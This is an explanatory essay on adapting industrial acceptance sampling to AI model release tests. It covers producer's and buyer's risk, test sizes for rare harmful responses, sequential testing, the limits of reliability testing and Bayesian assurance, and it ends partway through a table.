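# Acceptance sampling as a release test for frontier AI models: producer's risk, buyer's risk and assurance

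## Lots, samples and the two risks of a release decision

Inspectors in industrial quality control use acceptance sampling to decide whether a batch of goods, called a lot, is fit to ship. They test a random sample from the lot, count the defective items, and accept the whole lot if the count does not exceed a limit set beforehand. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page from the US standards agency's handbook of engineering statistics, lists three situations that call for the method: the test destroys the item, testing every item costs too much, or testing every item takes too long.

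Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day) face a decision that looks similar, which is whether to release a new model (go) or hold it back for further work (no-go). They can test the model on only a limited number of queries before release, and people will send it vastly more afterward. If each harmful response counts as a defect, a lab could borrow the factory's rule by testing n queries and releasing the model if at most c of the responses are harmful. This rule is attractive because factories can calculate the probability of each of its two errors, rejecting a good lot and accepting a bad one.

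### How a sampling plan works

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Laboratories worked out much of the method. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) defines a lot as a collection of pieces from a common source, with common quality characteristics, that a producer offers for acceptance at one time, such as an hour's or a day's output from a conveyor line. They wanted all the pieces in a lot to be made under essentially the same conditions and the sample to be random. They illustrated a random draw with a mixing bowl of numbered chips, one for each piece.

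The simplest sampling plan has two numbers, n and c. The inspector tests n items, accepts the lot if at most c are defective, and otherwise rejects it. Each item either meets the requirement or fails it, so a lamp that is slightly too dim counts the same as one that never lights.

A sample can mislead in either direction. To say how often, producer and buyer first have to name two defect rates. The acceptable rate, p0, is good enough that a lot should nearly always pass. The rejectable rate, p1, is bad enough that a lot should nearly always fail. Two probabilities then describe the plan:

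- The producer's risk, α, is the probability that a lot with defect rate p0 fails.
- The buyer's risk, β, is the probability that a lot with defect rate p1 passes.

In manufacturing, p0 is called the acceptable quality level, p1 the rejectable quality level or "lot tolerance percent defective", and β the consumer's risk. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values of 1% to 20% for both risks. The most common targets are 5% for α and 10% for β, according to CQE Academy, a training site for quality engineers. Neither target applies to a lot with a rate between p0 and p1. Such a lot may pass or fail, and the two parties have in effect agreed that either result is tolerable.

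If the lot is much larger than the sample, the number of defective items in the sample follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The probability that a lot with true defect rate p passes is the sum of the chances of finding 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c defective items:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, d) · pᵈ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, for d from 0 to c

where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d items out of n. A graph of this probability against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve. It starts at 1, where no item is defective, and falls towards 0 as p rises. An ideal test would have a curve with a vertical drop at the limit, so that every better lot passed and every worse one failed. Any test of a mere sample has a slope there instead, and α and β are readings taken at two points on that slope.

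### A small example

Suppose a buyer of electronic components tests 60 from each delivery and accepts the delivery if at most one is defective. If 1% of the components are defective, the chance of finding none in the sample is 0.99⁶⁰, or 0.547. The chance of finding exactly one is 60 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵⁹, or 0.332. The delivery therefore passes with probability 0.879. The same sum at other rates gives more points on the curve:

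| True defect rate | Probability of passing | Probability of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.963 | 0.037 |
| 1% | 0.879 | 0.121 |
| 2% | 0.662 | 0.338 |
| 5% | 0.192 | 0.808 |
| 10% | 0.014 | 0.986 |

If the parties have agreed on p0 = 1% and p1 = 5%, this plan has a producer's risk of about 12% and a buyer's risk of about 19%. Both are above the customary targets. The buyer would reject roughly one good delivery in eight and accept roughly one bad delivery in five.

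Changing c alone lowers one party's risk and raises the other's. With 60 tests and no defects allowed, the buyer's risk falls to 4.6%, but the producer's risk rises to 45%. With two defects allowed, the producer's risk is 2.2% and the buyer's risk is 42%. Lowering both risks takes a larger sample. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) works through an example with the same two defect rates, for lots of 1,000 pieces and a buyer's risk of 10%. Its charts give a sample of 130 with three defects allowed. By the binomial formula, a lot with 1% defective then fails about 4% of the time.

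Two points on the curve generally determine the plan. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* sets the probability of passing equal to 1 − α at p0 and to β at p1, and solves the two equations for n and c. The equations have no simple direct solution, so a computer searches for the whole numbers n and c that come closest to satisfying them.

Many plans give the buyer the same protection at p1, and they treat the producer very differently. In their 1941 paper Dodge and Romig compared plans for lots of 1,000 pieces, all with a buyer's risk of 10% at a defect rate of 3%. They measured the producer's risk at the rate the factory normally achieved, 0.45%:

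| Items tested (n) | Defects allowed (c) | Producer's risk at 0.45% | Average pieces inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

The plan that tolerates no defects protects the buyer no better than the others do at the 3% rate, though it sounds the strictest. It also fails more than a quarter of the factory's normal output. A lab that adopts the rule "no harmful response in testing" can expect a similar tradeoff. The test can be small, but it will often fail acceptable models unless their rate of harmful responses is far below p1.

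The last column reflects a step that a lab could not copy. When a lot failed, Dodge and Romig had inspectors check every remaining piece and replace the defective ones, which is why the plan with the smallest sample led to the most inspection overall. Because this removed the defects from failed lots, they could also guarantee that the average share of defective pieces leaving the factory would not exceed a limit. A lab cannot inspect the responses that a failed model has yet to give. It can only change the model, or the filters around it, and test again.

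### What the buyer's risk leaves out

A buyer's risk of 10% means that a bad lot has a 10% chance of being accepted if it is submitted. The share of accepted lots that are bad can be higher than 10%, because it also depends on how often the producer submits bad lots. Dodge and Romig saw in 1929 that buyers would prefer a limit on that share, but they did not base their method on one because they had no assurance that a producer's record would stay the same. The buyer's risk can be calculated without knowing that record.

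The difference can be large. Take the plan with 60 tests and one defect allowed, and suppose every lot has a defect rate of either 1% or 5%. If one lot in ten is at 5%, about 2.4% of the lots that pass are bad. If half the lots are at 5%, about 18% of those that pass are bad. The buyer's risk is 19% in both cases. The posterior buyer's risk is the probability that a lot is at least as bad as p1, given that it passed. It is closer to what someone deciding on a release wants to know, but calculating it requires some view, formed before the test, of how good the models are likely to be.

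### From Bell Laboratories to ISO 2859

Dodge and Romig traced the idea of a lot tolerance with a consumer's risk to work at Bell in 1924. The Second World War spread the idea, with ammunition as the standard case because testing a bullet uses it up. According to *Harold F. Dodge*, a biography by the American Society for Quality, Dodge advised the Secretary of War and belonged to the small group that developed the Army Ordnance sampling tables. The wartime system evolved into the military standard MIL-STD-105, first issued in February 1949 according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-105 › Historical Revision Information*. The final revision came out in 1989, and the Department of Defense cancelled the standard in February 1995. According to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105 Rev. E*, the department referred buyers to non-government standards such as ANSI/ASQC Z1.4.

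The international counterpart is the ISO 2859 series. The third edition of Part 1, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), replaced the 1999 edition in January 2026. ISO intends it for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one production process. Much of the buyer's protection comes from switching rules, which tighten inspection when quality deteriorates. These rules can't be applied to a single isolated lot, so Part 2, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), provides plans for isolated lots and short series. A lab that releases a few models a year is closer to this case than to a continuing series.

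### A harm rate for a model

To apply acceptance sampling to a model, a lab needs an equivalent of p. The lab tests a model version, which consists of a fixed set of weights (the numbers that training produces), a system prompt (the instructions that precede each conversation), filters and sampling settings (which control how random the wording of a response is). Changing any of these can change how often harm occurs, so it creates a new version.

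A version's per-query harm rate is the share of its responses that meet a written definition of harmful, measured over a stated stream of queries. The rate means little until the lab has fixed the unit, the stream and the definition.

The unit may be a single message, a whole conversation, or a task that the model carries out as an agent, using software tools over many steps. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful, independently of the others. Then about 2% of twenty-message conversations contain at least one harmful message, and so do about 18% of agent tasks that run to two hundred messages. If harmful messages instead cluster, say ten to each bad conversation, only 0.2% of twenty-message conversations contain any, even though the rate per message is the same. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last revision of MIL-STD-105,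 also allowed different units. The item under inspection could be an article, a length or an operation, and the plans extended to services and records.

The choice of stream can change the rate even more. Suppose a version gives a harmful response to 5% of queries from people who are trying to extract one, and to one in 100,000 of all other queries. If the first group sends one query in a thousand, the rate over the whole stream is about 6 in 100,000. This version would almost certainly pass a test that allows one harmful response in 60 queries from ordinary traffic. It would fail the same test about four times out of five if all 60 queries came from people trying to extract a harmful response. The two tests measure different rates, so a release rule has to specify which one it applies to.

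Factories seldom treat all defects alike. The Department of Defense classed defects as minor, major or critical, and allowed a separate acceptable rate for each class. Critical defects were those that judgement and experience indicate would endanger people who use or depend on the product. A lab could likewise set one rate for insulting replies and a far lower one for help with a weapon. The military plans covered acceptable rates of 0.01% or higher. At 0.01%, a model that answers ten million queries a day would give a thousand harmful responses daily. That is far too many for grave harms, but lower rates require much larger tests.

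### The proposed translation

| Factory term | Counterpart in a release test |
|---|---|
| Lot | One model version, standing for all the responses it will give in use |
| Item | One response, conversation or agent task |
| Defect | A response that is harmful under the written definition |
| Producer | The lab that built the model |
| Buyer | The users, and anyone else whom a harmful response could hurt |
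| Specification | The definition of harm, the unit and the stream of queries, with the rates p0 and p1 |

The buyer's row fits least well. *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, a guide from the statistics software company Minitab, advises the supplier and customer to agree on both rates. Dodge and Romig allowed for a buyer inside the same firm, such as an assembly department receiving another department's parts, and a lab's release committee could take that role. But an assembly department has to work with the bad parts it accepts. A release committee that sets p1 and β is choosing a risk that falls largely on people outside the company, while the company itself bears the delay and lost revenue if an acceptable model fails the test.

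The arithmetic applies to model responses as it does to manufactured parts, provided its premises hold. Dodge and Romig assumed a lot of uniform quality, a random sample, and an inspection that never overlooks a defect. For a model version, the first premise requires that future responses behave like a batch with one stable harm rate, which is open to doubt. The second requires that the test queries be a random draw from the queries people will later send. The third requires that the grader, the person or model that labels the responses, label every one correctly. If the grader missed half the harmful responses, a version with a harm rate of 5% would appear to have a rate of 2.5%, and its chance of passing the 60-query test would rise from 19% to 56%. A lab that followed its plan exactly would still report a buyer's risk of 19%. It is therefore unsettled whether a release rule adapted from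 lot inspection controls the producer's and buyer's risks.

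## How many queries a release test needs

Assuming for now that the three premises of lot inspection hold for a model version, the two rates and two risks the lab has chosen determine how many queries the test needs.

### Allowing no failures

A zero-failure plan sets c = 0, so a single harmful response fails the version. Of all fixed-size plans with a given p1 and β, it needs the fewest queries. A version with harm rate p1 answers one query harmlessly with probability 1 − p1, and n independent queries with probability (1 − p1)ⁿ. That is its chance of passing, and the lab wants it to be no more than β:

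(1 − p1)ⁿ ≤ β, so n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p1)

With p1 = 1 in 10,000 and β = 5%, the formula gives n = 29,956 queries. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) used the same formula to size tests of software that judges whether a shopper is old enough to buy restricted goods. One of their targets was 95% confidence that the software errs less than 0.5% of the time (β = 5% and p1 = 0.5%). The formula gives 598 under-age faces, which they rounded up to 600.

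When p1 is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p1 is almost exactly −p1, and the logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so n is about 3/p1. Statisticians call this the rule of three and often use it in reverse: after n queries with no harmful response, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate. Predicting the next batch of responses from a clean test takes a separate calculation. The 3 applies to a buyer's risk of 5%, and becomes 2.3 for a risk of 10%, 4.6 for 1% and 6.9 for 0.1%. Cutting β by a factor of fifty, from 5% to 0.1%, therefore multiplies the number of queries by only 2.3, while cutting p1 by the same factor multiplies it by about fifty.

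The small sample leaves the producer with a high risk of failing a good version. A version with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times lower than p1, the rate the test is meant to catch, has only a 0.741 chance of getting through 29,956 queries without a harmful response, so it fails about 26% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a version would need a rate of about 1 in 584,000, which is 58 times lower than p1.

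### Allowing a few

Allowing a few harmful responses in a larger sample corrects most of this. The plans below all have a buyer's risk of 5% at 1 in 10,000, with the larger sample sizes rounded up to the next ten:

| Harmful responses allowed (c) | Queries (n) | Producer's risk at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 25.9% |
| 1 | 47,440 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 62,960 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 77,540 | 0.8% |

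Allowing two failures instead of none roughly doubles the number of queries and cuts the producer's risk by a factor of ten. For most labs that would be worthwhile, since wrongly failing a model can waste weeks of work and the extra 33,000 queries may cost a few hundred dollars.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues still prefer zero failures, at least where testing is cheap and easy to repeat. They point out that an allowance for failures can be either a deliberate tolerance of errors or an excuse for bad items in the test set, and that a zero-failure rule forces the tester to clean up the test set instead. This seems right as far as it goes. A lab that finds a mislabelled response should correct the label without changing c. But repeated testing also creates a risk, so a release rule has to limit the number of attempts as well as the number of failures. If a lab can resubmit an unchanged version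 with fresh queries each time it fails, a version at p1 has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of passing within three attempts.

For a given number of allowed failures, the test grows in proportion to 1/p1:

| Rejectable harm rate (p1) | Queries, no failures allowed | Queries, two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 62,960 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 629,600 |
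| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 6.3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 29,957,322 | 63 million |

The buyer's risk is 5% throughout. The producer's risks barely change from row to row, provided that p0 stays at a tenth of p1.

### When acceptable and rejectable rates are close

A factor of ten between p0 and p1 is a wide gap. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, gives an example with a much narrower one. With a consumer's risk of 10%, a test of 7,780 miles that allows one failure has a producer's risk of 58%. Extending the test to 18,550 miles and allowing five failures still leaves that risk at 32%. These figures are consistent with a "good" system that fails half as often as the limit permits.

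The next table shows the smallest fixed-size plans that keep both α and β at or below 5%, with p1 held at 1 in 10,000:

| Acceptable harm rate (p0) | p1 divided by p0 | Failures allowed (c) | Queries (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 | 62,960 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 5 | 4 | 91,500 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 3 | 9 | 157,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 22 | 314,000 |
| 1 in 15,000 | 1.5 | 66 | 810,000 |
| 1 in 12,000 | 1.2 | about 325 | 3.6 million |

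The random error in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so when the two rates are close, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many queries. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, where they tried to certify which of several actions best rescues an AI agent after a failure. When the best action led the rest by 40 percentage points, 128 runs of each action were enough to identify it 97.9% of the time. When the gap was 6 points, 512 runs were enough less than 0.1% of the time. Their bound is cautious and their task differs from a release test, but a lab whose models usually land just below its limit should expect a similar rise in the number of queries it needs.

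### Stopping early

A fixed-size test often continues long after the result is clear. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, let the results decide when to stop. Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the harm rate is p1, divided by their probability if it is p0. With p0 = 1 in 100,000, p1 = 1 in 10,000 and both risks set at 5%, it works like this:

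1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After a harmful response, multiply the ratio by p1/p0, which is 10. After a harmless one, multiply it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), which is about 0.99991.
3. If the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 19, stop and fail the version.
4. If it drops to β/(1 − α), which is 1/19, stop and pass the version. Otherwise send another query and return to step 2.

A version that gives no harmful response passes after 32,715 queries. Each harmful response adds about 25,580 queries to that number. One harmful response alone cannot fail the version, because it raises the ratio to at most 10. The version fails if it gives two harmful responses within about the first 18,450 queries, or three within the first 44,000.

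On average, this test takes about 41,700 queries for a version at p0 and 24,800 for one at p1. The comparable fixed plan takes 62,960 for both, so the savings are 34% and 61%. Wald's two limits are approximations, because a single harmful response can push the ratio well past 19. The actual risks are about 2.4% for the producer and 5.1% for the buyer, close to those of the fixed plan. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average at either p0 or p1.

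Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how large the saving can be. They modelled the accumulating evidence as a Brownian motion, a continuous random path that approximates a long series of small steps. When the two risks are equal, the sequential test reduces the average sample by between 36% and 75%, with a reduction of 51% if both risks are 5% and 58% if both are 1%. Evidence about rare harms arrives in a few large jumps, so it fits this model only roughly, and a version at p0 in the example therefore saves slightly less than their minimum. Unequal risks also reduce the saving. With α at 5% and β at 0.1%, their formulas give a saving of 43% under whichever rate makes the test longer, and for some very small, very unequal risks the saving almost disappears.

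A lab would also have to accept not knowing in advance how many queries a test will take. A version with a rate of 4 in 100,000, between p0 and p1, needs about 53,000 queries on average, and any single test can run much longer. *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, from the British standards body BSI, gives standard plans of this kind for industry. It covers samples from a continuing process, and also isolated lots if they are large and the expected share of defective items is well below 10%. It assumes that defects occur independently.

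### Peeking at a fixed-size test

Testers sometimes want to save queries, as a sequential test does, while keeping the rules of a fixed test. Suppose a lab checks its results after 29,956 queries and releases the model if no response was harmful. Otherwise it continues to 47,440 queries and releases the model if at most one response in total was harmful. If the model fails again, the lab continues to 62,960 queries and allows at most two. Each rule has a buyer's risk of 5% when used alone. Together they give a version at p1 three chances to pass, and it passes with probability 9.4%, nearly twice the 5% buyer's risk that the lab would report.

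A lab can sometimes stop a test early without changing the result. In the plan that allows two failures, it can stop at the third harmful response, because the version would fail anyway.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapts a remedy from clinical trials to AI benchmarks. The tester fixes the number of looks in advance and applies the same stricter threshold at each one to keep the total error within its limit. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. Release tests for rare harms are unlikely to save as much. The method assumes that the test statistic is approximately normal, a poor assumption when the decision depends on two or three harmful responses in 60,000. Wald's test does not require this. Other methods, which the survey *Are We Testing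 Too Much?* (2026) calls anytime-valid, also let the tester check after every result.

### The case that testing cannot reach low enough rates

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced a similar problem decades earlier, with much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could show that such software was reliable enough. Their example is a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. On average, the first failure would come after 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or after 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. An adequate test would take even longer, because one that ends at the first failure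 leaves both α and β very large.

They also examined two ways around the problem. One was to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

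The other was redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs and vote on every output, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a trillion, as long as their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cited an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A lab that filters its model's responses could make the same mistake of assuming independence. If the model misbehaves on 1 query in 10,000 and the filter misses 1 harmful response in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives 1 in 10 million. But an oddly phrased request may cause both to fail, and confirming the combined rate directly would take the 30 million queries that the multiplication was supposed to avoid.

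*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. It starts with a long run without failures and works out what that run shows about reliability. Someone with no prior view of a system's reliability who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Such a test could convince them that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they already believed something close to that. Debugging didn't help much either, because in data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, so even a long test would miss most of them. One response was to require less reliability from the software. The paper mentions UK nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume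 a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 per demand, with separate safety mechanisms to cover the rest.

### What cheap queries change

That nuclear limit is the same p1 that a lab can test with 29,956 queries. Much of the difference between testing flight software and testing a language model is that a flight controller has to run for the required number of hours, whereas a lab can send thousands of queries at once. At 1,000 responses a second, a zero-failure test for 1 in 10 million takes a little over eight hours. If generating and grading a short response costs one cent, the test costs about $300,000, which is expensive for a test but small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Butler and Finelli's flight example, however, requires a failure rate of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input. At the same speed, a zero-failure test for that rate would take some 34,000 years.

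Longer or harder tasks quickly make the test more expensive. If each query is an agent task that costs $5 to run, the test for a rate of 1 in 10,000 costs $150,000, and the test for 1 in 10 million costs $150 million. Human graders who spend a minute on each response would need 500 hours for the smaller test and 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, for the larger.

Scale of use is a harder obstacle to overcome. To show that a version will average less than one harmful response in its next m queries, a lab has to rule out a rate of 1/m, which takes 3m test queries by the rule of three. For a model that answers ten million queries a day, a standard of one harmful response a year takes about 11 billion test queries, or three years' traffic. Faster hardware doesn't help much, because a test query takes about as much computing to answer as a user's query, and cheaper queries tend to bring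 more use. Butler and Finelli allowed that even very low failure rates may be measurable for a system that receives inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. For example, a hospital that asks a model 10,000 questions a year could test the same standard with 30,000 questions. This exception doesn't cover a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, at least for harms so grave that one a year is too many. For such harms, a lab needs methods that get more information from each query than a simple count of harmful responses does.

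Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said that the lowest failure rate testing can support depends on the system and the evidence available. They denied having set a fixed limit, which is how some engineers had read the 1993 papers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

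Littlewood and Strigini also noted that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive testing feasible, and that the main doubts were then about the test equipment and the "oracle" used to judge whether each output is correct. In a release test, the oracle is the grader. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses would raise about 30 false alarms in a test of 29,956 queries, so even a perfect model would almost certainly fail a zero-failure plan unless someone rechecked every flag.

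## Assurance about the next batch of responses

A sampling plan limits how often good versions fail and bad versions pass, but once a version has passed, a release committee wants to know how likely that version is to behave acceptably over the next day or month of use. Reliability engineers call this kind of probability "assurance", but they use the word in at least three senses.

### Three meanings of assurance

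An engineer who reports a product's reliability, the share of items that work, should also report a level of confidence in it. Joshi (2023), in *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments*, defines assurance as the value at which reliability and confidence are equal, an idea Joshi credits to Fulton. After n tests without a failure, the confidence in a reliability of r is 1 − rⁿ, so the assurance a solves a = 1 − aⁿ. An assurance of 95% requires 59 tests without a failure, and 99% requires 459.

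Joshi's figure requires p1 and β to be equal, so an assurance of 95% comes from a zero-failure plan with both set at 5%. This is convenient for machine parts but wasteful for rare harms. A lab that wanted to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would also have to cut its buyer's risk to 1 in 10,000, and would need 92,099 clean queries instead of the 29,956 needed at a buyer's risk of 5%.

Wilson and Farrow (2019), in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing*, use a second meaning of assurance, taken from clinical trials. It is the probability, calculated before any testing, that a product will pass. They calculate it by averaging the probability of passing over all possible failure rates, weighted by how likely the producer thinks each rate is. One of their examples is an emergency diesel generator for a nuclear plant, with a target reliability of 96%.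 The assumed beliefs gave the generator an 80% chance of meeting the target, so the assurance could never exceed 80%. It was 76.8% with 10,000 tests and 79.4% with 100,000. A longer test is better at telling good generators from bad ones, but it doesn't change the chance that the generator meets the target. Using records from 63 generators of the same type raised the 80% limit to almost 100%.

This figure helps a lab decide whether a test is worth running. It is not evidence of safety, because a lab could raise it by loosening the test.

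The third meaning is the one that matters for a release. From here on, "assurance" means the probability that the next m items will meet a specification, given the test results. *Acceptance sampling using judgmental and randomly selected samples* (2010), a report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, calculates a similar probability. Experts choose the riskier items for testing, and inspectors sample the rest at random. If every tested item is acceptable, the report's model gives the probability that a large percentage of the untested items are also acceptable.

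### Three clean tests and five items to come

A very small example shows how easily these ideas get mixed up. In a follow-up paper, *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Finite Samples of Success-Failure Experiments* (2023), Joshi considers a producer who has tested three items without a failure and plans to make only five more. The assurance, in Joshi's sense, is 75%:

1. Allow two failures among the five. At least six of the eight items then work, which is a reliability of 75%.
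2. Find the confidence that no more than two of the five will fail. Joshi replaces this with the claim that the failure rate is at most 2 in 5. At exactly that rate, three tests would all succeed with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, so the confidence is 78.4%.
3. Take the lower of the two figures, 75%. Allowing one failure or three gives a worse result.

With an unlimited number of items to come, the figure would be 68.2%. It does not fall steadily as the batch grows, because a batch of a given size can have only certain reliabilities. With four items to come, the figure is 71.4%, which is lower than with five.

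Joshi's 75% includes the three items that have already passed. Of the five items that customers will receive, only three, or 60%, have to work for the claim to hold. Users of a model never see its test responses, so a release specification should count only future responses.

The confidence of 78.4% also changes with the method:

| Method | Calculation | Confidence that at most 2 of the 5 fail |
|---|---|---|
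| Joshi's shortcut | 1 − 0.6³ | 78.4% |
| Hypergeometric argument | 1 − C(5, 3)/C(8, 3) | 82.1% |
| Uniform prior | 1 − C(6, 4)/C(9, 4) | 88.1% |

Joshi's shortcut is about a long-run failure rate, which does not determine the number of failures in a particular batch. A process that fails 2 times in 5 on average will still produce three or more failures in a batch of five about 32% of the time.

The hypergeometric argument treats the eight items as one finished lot. If the claim is false, at least three of the eight are bad. An inspector who picks three of the eight at random misses every bad one with probability at most 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or 17.9%. This is lower than 21.6% mainly because removing a good item raises the share of bad ones among those left.

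Like the buyer's risk, the first two figures describe how often a test would expose a bad lot or process. The third figure is a probability about the five items themselves, given the three results. It requires a prior, meaning beliefs about the failure rate held before testing. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Here this assumption has the same effect as one more clean test, so the calculation matches a hypergeometric one with four items tested out of nine.

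### From a clean test to a clean batch

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for a model. Suppose a version has answered n test queries without a harmful response, and the specification requires the next m responses all to be harmless.

1. Before the test, the uniform prior gives every harm rate p the same weight.
2. A version with harm rate p gets through n queries cleanly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The test therefore changes the weight on each p to (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, where the factor n + 1 makes the weights add up to 1.
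3. The same version gets through the next m queries cleanly with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. Averaging this over the new weights means integrating (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ from 0 to 1.

P(next m clean) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n, the result is about one half. Littlewood and Strigini likewise gave a program that had run for 1,000 hours without failure an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An assurance of 95% takes 19m − 1 clean tests, or about 19 for every future query, and an assurance of 99% takes about 99 for every future query. For a model that answers ten million queries a day, 95% assurance of a single clean day would take about 190 million clean test queries.

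This is far more than the 3m clean queries needed, under the rule of three, to rule out an average of one harmful response per batch. After 3m clean queries, the assurance that the next m responses will all be harmless is only 75%, because a version with a lower average will still produce a harmful response in many batches.

The factor of 19 depends on the prior. Before testing, a uniform prior implies a 99.99% chance that the harm rate is above 1 in 10,000, which is very pessimistic for a model trained to refuse harmful requests. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022) reviews default priors for data with few failures. A common default, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates close to 0 and close to 1. With it, the assurance is about 71% when m equals n, and reaching 95% takes about 9.3 clean tests per future query. The two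 default priors therefore lead to test sizes that differ by a factor of two, though neither uses any information about the model.

Harmful responses in the test lower the assurance quickly. If r of the n test queries produce harmful responses, the chance that the next m responses will all be clean is about (n/(n + m))ʳ⁺¹ under the uniform prior. The plan that tests 62,960 queries and allows two failures would pass both a version that gave no harmful responses and a version that gave two. For the next 10,000 queries, the assurance is 86% for the first version and only 64% for the second, a difference that is lost if the lab records only that each version passed.

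### Specifications that allow some failures

Few products could meet a specification of no harmful responses at all for long. A specification may instead allow up to k harmful responses among the next m. After n clean tests, a uniform prior gives a probability of about 1 − (m/(n + m))ᵏ⁺¹ that the version will meet it. The table applies this to a version that has passed the zero-failure test of 29,956 queries:

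| Queries to come (m) | Chance of no harmful response | Chance of at most 1 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 75.0% | 93.7% |
| 100,000 | 23.1% | 94.4% |
| 1 million | 2.9% | 94.9% |
| 10 million | 0.3% | 95.0% |

As the batch grows, the assurance of no failures falls toward zero, while the assurance of at most 1 failure per 10,000 responses approaches 95%. In a very large batch, the observed rate is almost the same as the long-run rate, so requiring the batch to stay within that limit adds little to what the sampling plan already required.

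An allowance of 1 per 10,000 suits only minor harms. For grave harms, it makes sense to start with the acceptable chance of any such harm in the whole batch and calculate the rate from that. Littlewood and Strigini used this kind of reasoning to check the requirement that a critical aircraft system fail less than once in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They thought the requirement was reasonable because the system would be one of many on the aircraft.

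### Three versions of both risks

A prior also changes the meaning of the producer's and buyer's risks. Wilson and Farrow set out three versions of each. In terms of harm rates they are:

| Version | Producer's risk | Buyer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | P(fails, if p = p0) | P(passes, if p = p1) |
| Average | P(fails, if p ≤ p0) | P(passes, if p ≥ p1) |
| Posterior | P(p ≤ p0, if it failed) | P(p ≥ p1, if it passed) |

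The classical risks, α and β, need no prior. The average risks cover every version that is at least as good as p0, or at least as bad as p1, weighted by how common each is. They can't be higher than the classical risks, because a version worse than p1 is less likely to pass than one at p1. Suppose half of a lab's bad versions have a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and the other half have twice that. With 62,960 queries and two failures allowed, the classical buyer's risk is 5% and the average buyer's risk is 2.5%.

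The posterior risks are conditional on the test result and, as with the deliveries of components earlier, depend on the share of candidates that are bad. For the same plan, suppose every candidate has a harm rate of either p0 = 1 in 100,000 (good) or p1 = 1 in 10,000 (bad). Good candidates pass with probability 0.974 and bad ones with probability 0.05. If 20% of candidates are bad, then 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, of all candidates are bad and pass, while 0.8 × 0.974, or 77.9%, are good and pass. Bad candidates therefore make up 1/78.9 of those that pass, so the posterior buyer's risk is about 1.3%.

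| Share of candidates at p1 | Chance of passing | Posterior buyer's risk | Posterior producer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 1.3% | 9.9% |
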